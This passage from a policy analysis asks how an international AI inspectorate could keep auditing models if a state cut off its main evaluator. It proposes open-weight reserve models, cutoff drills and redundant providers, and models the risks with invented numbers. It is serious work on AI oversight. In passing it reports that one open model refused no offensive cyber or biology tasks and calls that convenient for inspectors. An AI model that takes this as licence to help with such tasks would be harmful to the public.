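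The test-ban organisation in Vienna relies on a network of about 300 stations that listen for nuclear explosions and sample the air. Countries host the stations, but the data go to the organisation's own International Data Centre. The centre analyses the data and shares them, along with its results, with member states, whose own experts can repeat the analysis. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. The treaty has never entered into force, and a Russian deputy minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. The data centre and the stations in other countries kept working.

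The worst failure of dependence came from borrowing staff and equipment. The UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and used American spy planes. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The commission never recovered its credibility, and the Security Council replaced it that December with a body that employed its own staff. An AI inspectorate that used a model through a member state's account would run a similar risk, because that state might see every test.

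Governments have also put pressure on inspectorates without restricting their tools, in ways that a reserve model would not have countered. The United States suspended its participation in the IAEA for several months in 1982 and 1983 in a dispute over Israel's credentials, and in 2002 it led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's first director-general.

### Choosing and preparing a reserve model

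The reserve could be a closed model from another state or an open-weight model on the inspectorate's own machines. An inspectorate mainly wants to avoid losing both models at once, so depending on two foreign suppliers is better than depending on one. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council warns African governments that adding a Chinese supplier to an American one offers "a choice between two foreign dependencies", and she also mentions content controls that follow the Chinese state's interests. Her warning is fair for a government that wants independence.

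Having a rival's model in reserve also gives the American and Chinese governments a strong reason not to order a cutoff. An American order, for example, would leave a Chinese model to carry out every inspection, including those in California.

An open-weight copy protects better against a cutoff, and it has few or no filters to interrupt a test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. This lack of refusals is alarming for the public, but it makes an inspector's tests easier to run. The inspectorate would need enough chips to run its copy. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would probably need three servers.

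The reserve model is useful only if the inspectors have measured its detection rates before they need it. They could also use it for a tenth of the real audits in every inspection. In the invented case, they would run 120 of the 1,200 audits once with each model. Like the OPCW's second laboratory, the reserve would then provide some independent support for the findings, as well as a warning if either model had changed.

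Drills would show whether the switch works in practice. The test-ban organisation rehearsed a whole on-site inspection in Jordan in 2014, with years of preparation. A drill for an evaluator model could be much smaller:

1. The director picks a day during a practice inspection and tells nobody on the team.
2. Technicians block the main provider and every other service under the same state's law, such as cloud storage, software updates and payments.
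3. Inspectors who are citizens of that state stop work, because sanctions might forbid them to continue.
4. The others switch to the reserve. Observers record how long it takes to complete the first valid audit and how many planted faults the team then finds.

The third step may be the most revealing, because the inspectorate could find that the only engineer who knows how to start the reserve model is American.

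In the invented inspection, the team tests four behaviours on each testing day. If it could switch to the reserve model within a day, a cutoff on day 12 would make it miss four behaviours instead of 36. The threat of a cutoff would also be much weaker. With ten inspections under way and a 5% risk of an 18-day cutoff, a one-day switch would reduce the expected loss from nine inspection days to half a day.

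### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days. Each lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

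The lag between open-weight and frontier models is longer in some of the fields that matter most to an inspectorate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, compared with an average of four months for general ability in May. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

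Public benchmarks may overstate the performance of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available for training. An inspectorate would keep its tests private, so the longer lag may be the better guide.

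Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In September closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the lag is

$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

Mozilla concluded that either kind of model is adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A single 60-turn audit would probably take a person much less time than that.

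Open models should therefore be good enough for several inspection tasks, despite the lag. They already served as judges in the study by Slater and colleagues. They could also repeat standard tests from a fixed list, search documents and check a developer's code for routine violations. The lag matters more when inspectors look for unknown ways to make a new model misbehave, or try to find out how dangerous its hacking abilities are. A weaker evaluator could miss the problem in these cases, so the inspectorate should wait for a better model or state openly what it has not tested.

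The lag also shrinks over time because an inspectorate would keep using the same version of its main evaluator while downloadable models improved. If it had adopted Claude Fable 5 in June and kept it for a year, it could have downloaded a model with a similar general score by December. Similar scores don't guarantee that the two models would find the same number of faults, but the reserve would be seriously weaker only in the first few months after the inspectorate adopted a new evaluator.

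### Whether companies will keep releasing weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and the Chinese government has begun to consider limiting foreign access to them. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a meeting, which Reuters revealed in July, between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed ways to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, including a ban on public release. Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (1 October 2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will probably not remain free to download.

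Two weeks later the ministry published its draft export list, which would require an automatic licence for each new open release. In the Center for a New American Security's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Washington think tank saw the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued more cautiously that Beijing is not stopping the releases now but is making clear that it can.

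Thorbecke's reading fits the evidence better so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025 but that the releases have kept coming. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the draft. China also gains influence from these releases. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

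The United States could restrict open weights too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could enforce it.

A ban would not affect copies the inspectorate already had, but those copies would fall further behind closed models. At the pace Mozilla measured, the tasks closed models can handle become about 4.5 times as long in a year. If open releases stopped when closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the reserve model could, a year later they could handle tasks almost eight times as long. The inspectorate should download each strong new open model when it appears, even without an immediate plan to use it.

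### Two providers in one state or in two

Some invented numbers show why the second provider's location matters. Suppose that each year a state has a 5% chance of stopping all its providers from serving the inspectorate, and a given provider has a 10% chance of failing for some other reason. An inspectorate with one provider then has a 14.5% risk of losing its model (1 − 0.95 × 0.90).

With two providers in the same state, it loses both if the state cuts them off, or if the state does nothing and both fail separately:

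$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \approx 0.06$$

With two providers in independent states, each has its own 14.5% risk:

$$0.145 \times 0.145 \approx 0.02$$

| Arrangement | Risk of losing every model within a year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 14.5% |
| Two providers in one state | 6.0% |
| Three providers in one state | 5.1% |
| Two providers in independent states | 2.1% |

Adding a third provider in the same state hardly lowers the risk of losing access, because there is still a 5% chance that the state cuts off all of them.

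The table understates the advantage of a second state if most cutoffs are short. The 2.1% includes years in which one provider fails in February and the other in October, even though the inspectorate would have had a working model throughout. Two 18-day cutoffs at random times in the same year have about a 10% chance of overlapping, which reduces the risk of having no model to roughly 0.2%. A state that cuts off all its providers does so at the same time, so the risk with two providers in one state stays at about 5%.

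These figures assume that the two states act independently, but they may not. On 7 July 2026, 25 days after the US order on Anthropic's models, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the plan as mirroring the American move. If each state had a 50% chance of cutting off its providers in a year when the other did, the risk of losing both models would rise from 2.1% to 3.9%. If the states always acted together, the risk would be 6%, the same as with two providers in one state.

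The two governments could also react separately to the same event, such as a new hacking ability that frightened both or a finding that embarrassed both. One state can also affect the other's provider, for example if a European company depends on American chips or cloud services. A Chinese provider may not be fully independent either. An August commentary from CNAS (2026) urged the United States to "go on offense against China’s AI developers", and such measures could disrupt an inspectorate's Chinese reserve even if they had nothing to do with inspections.

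The two models may be too similar. If a Chinese company trained its model partly on an American model's answers, as US agencies allege several have done, the two might miss the same faults. The inspectorate would still have a working evaluator after a cutoff, but agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than agreement between two chemical laboratories. Inspectors can check for this with their reference set of known faults. If each model finds 80% of the faults and their mistakes are independent, only about 4% of the faults should be missed by both. If the figure is 15%, the models miss mostly the same faults, and the inspectorate should look for a different reserve.
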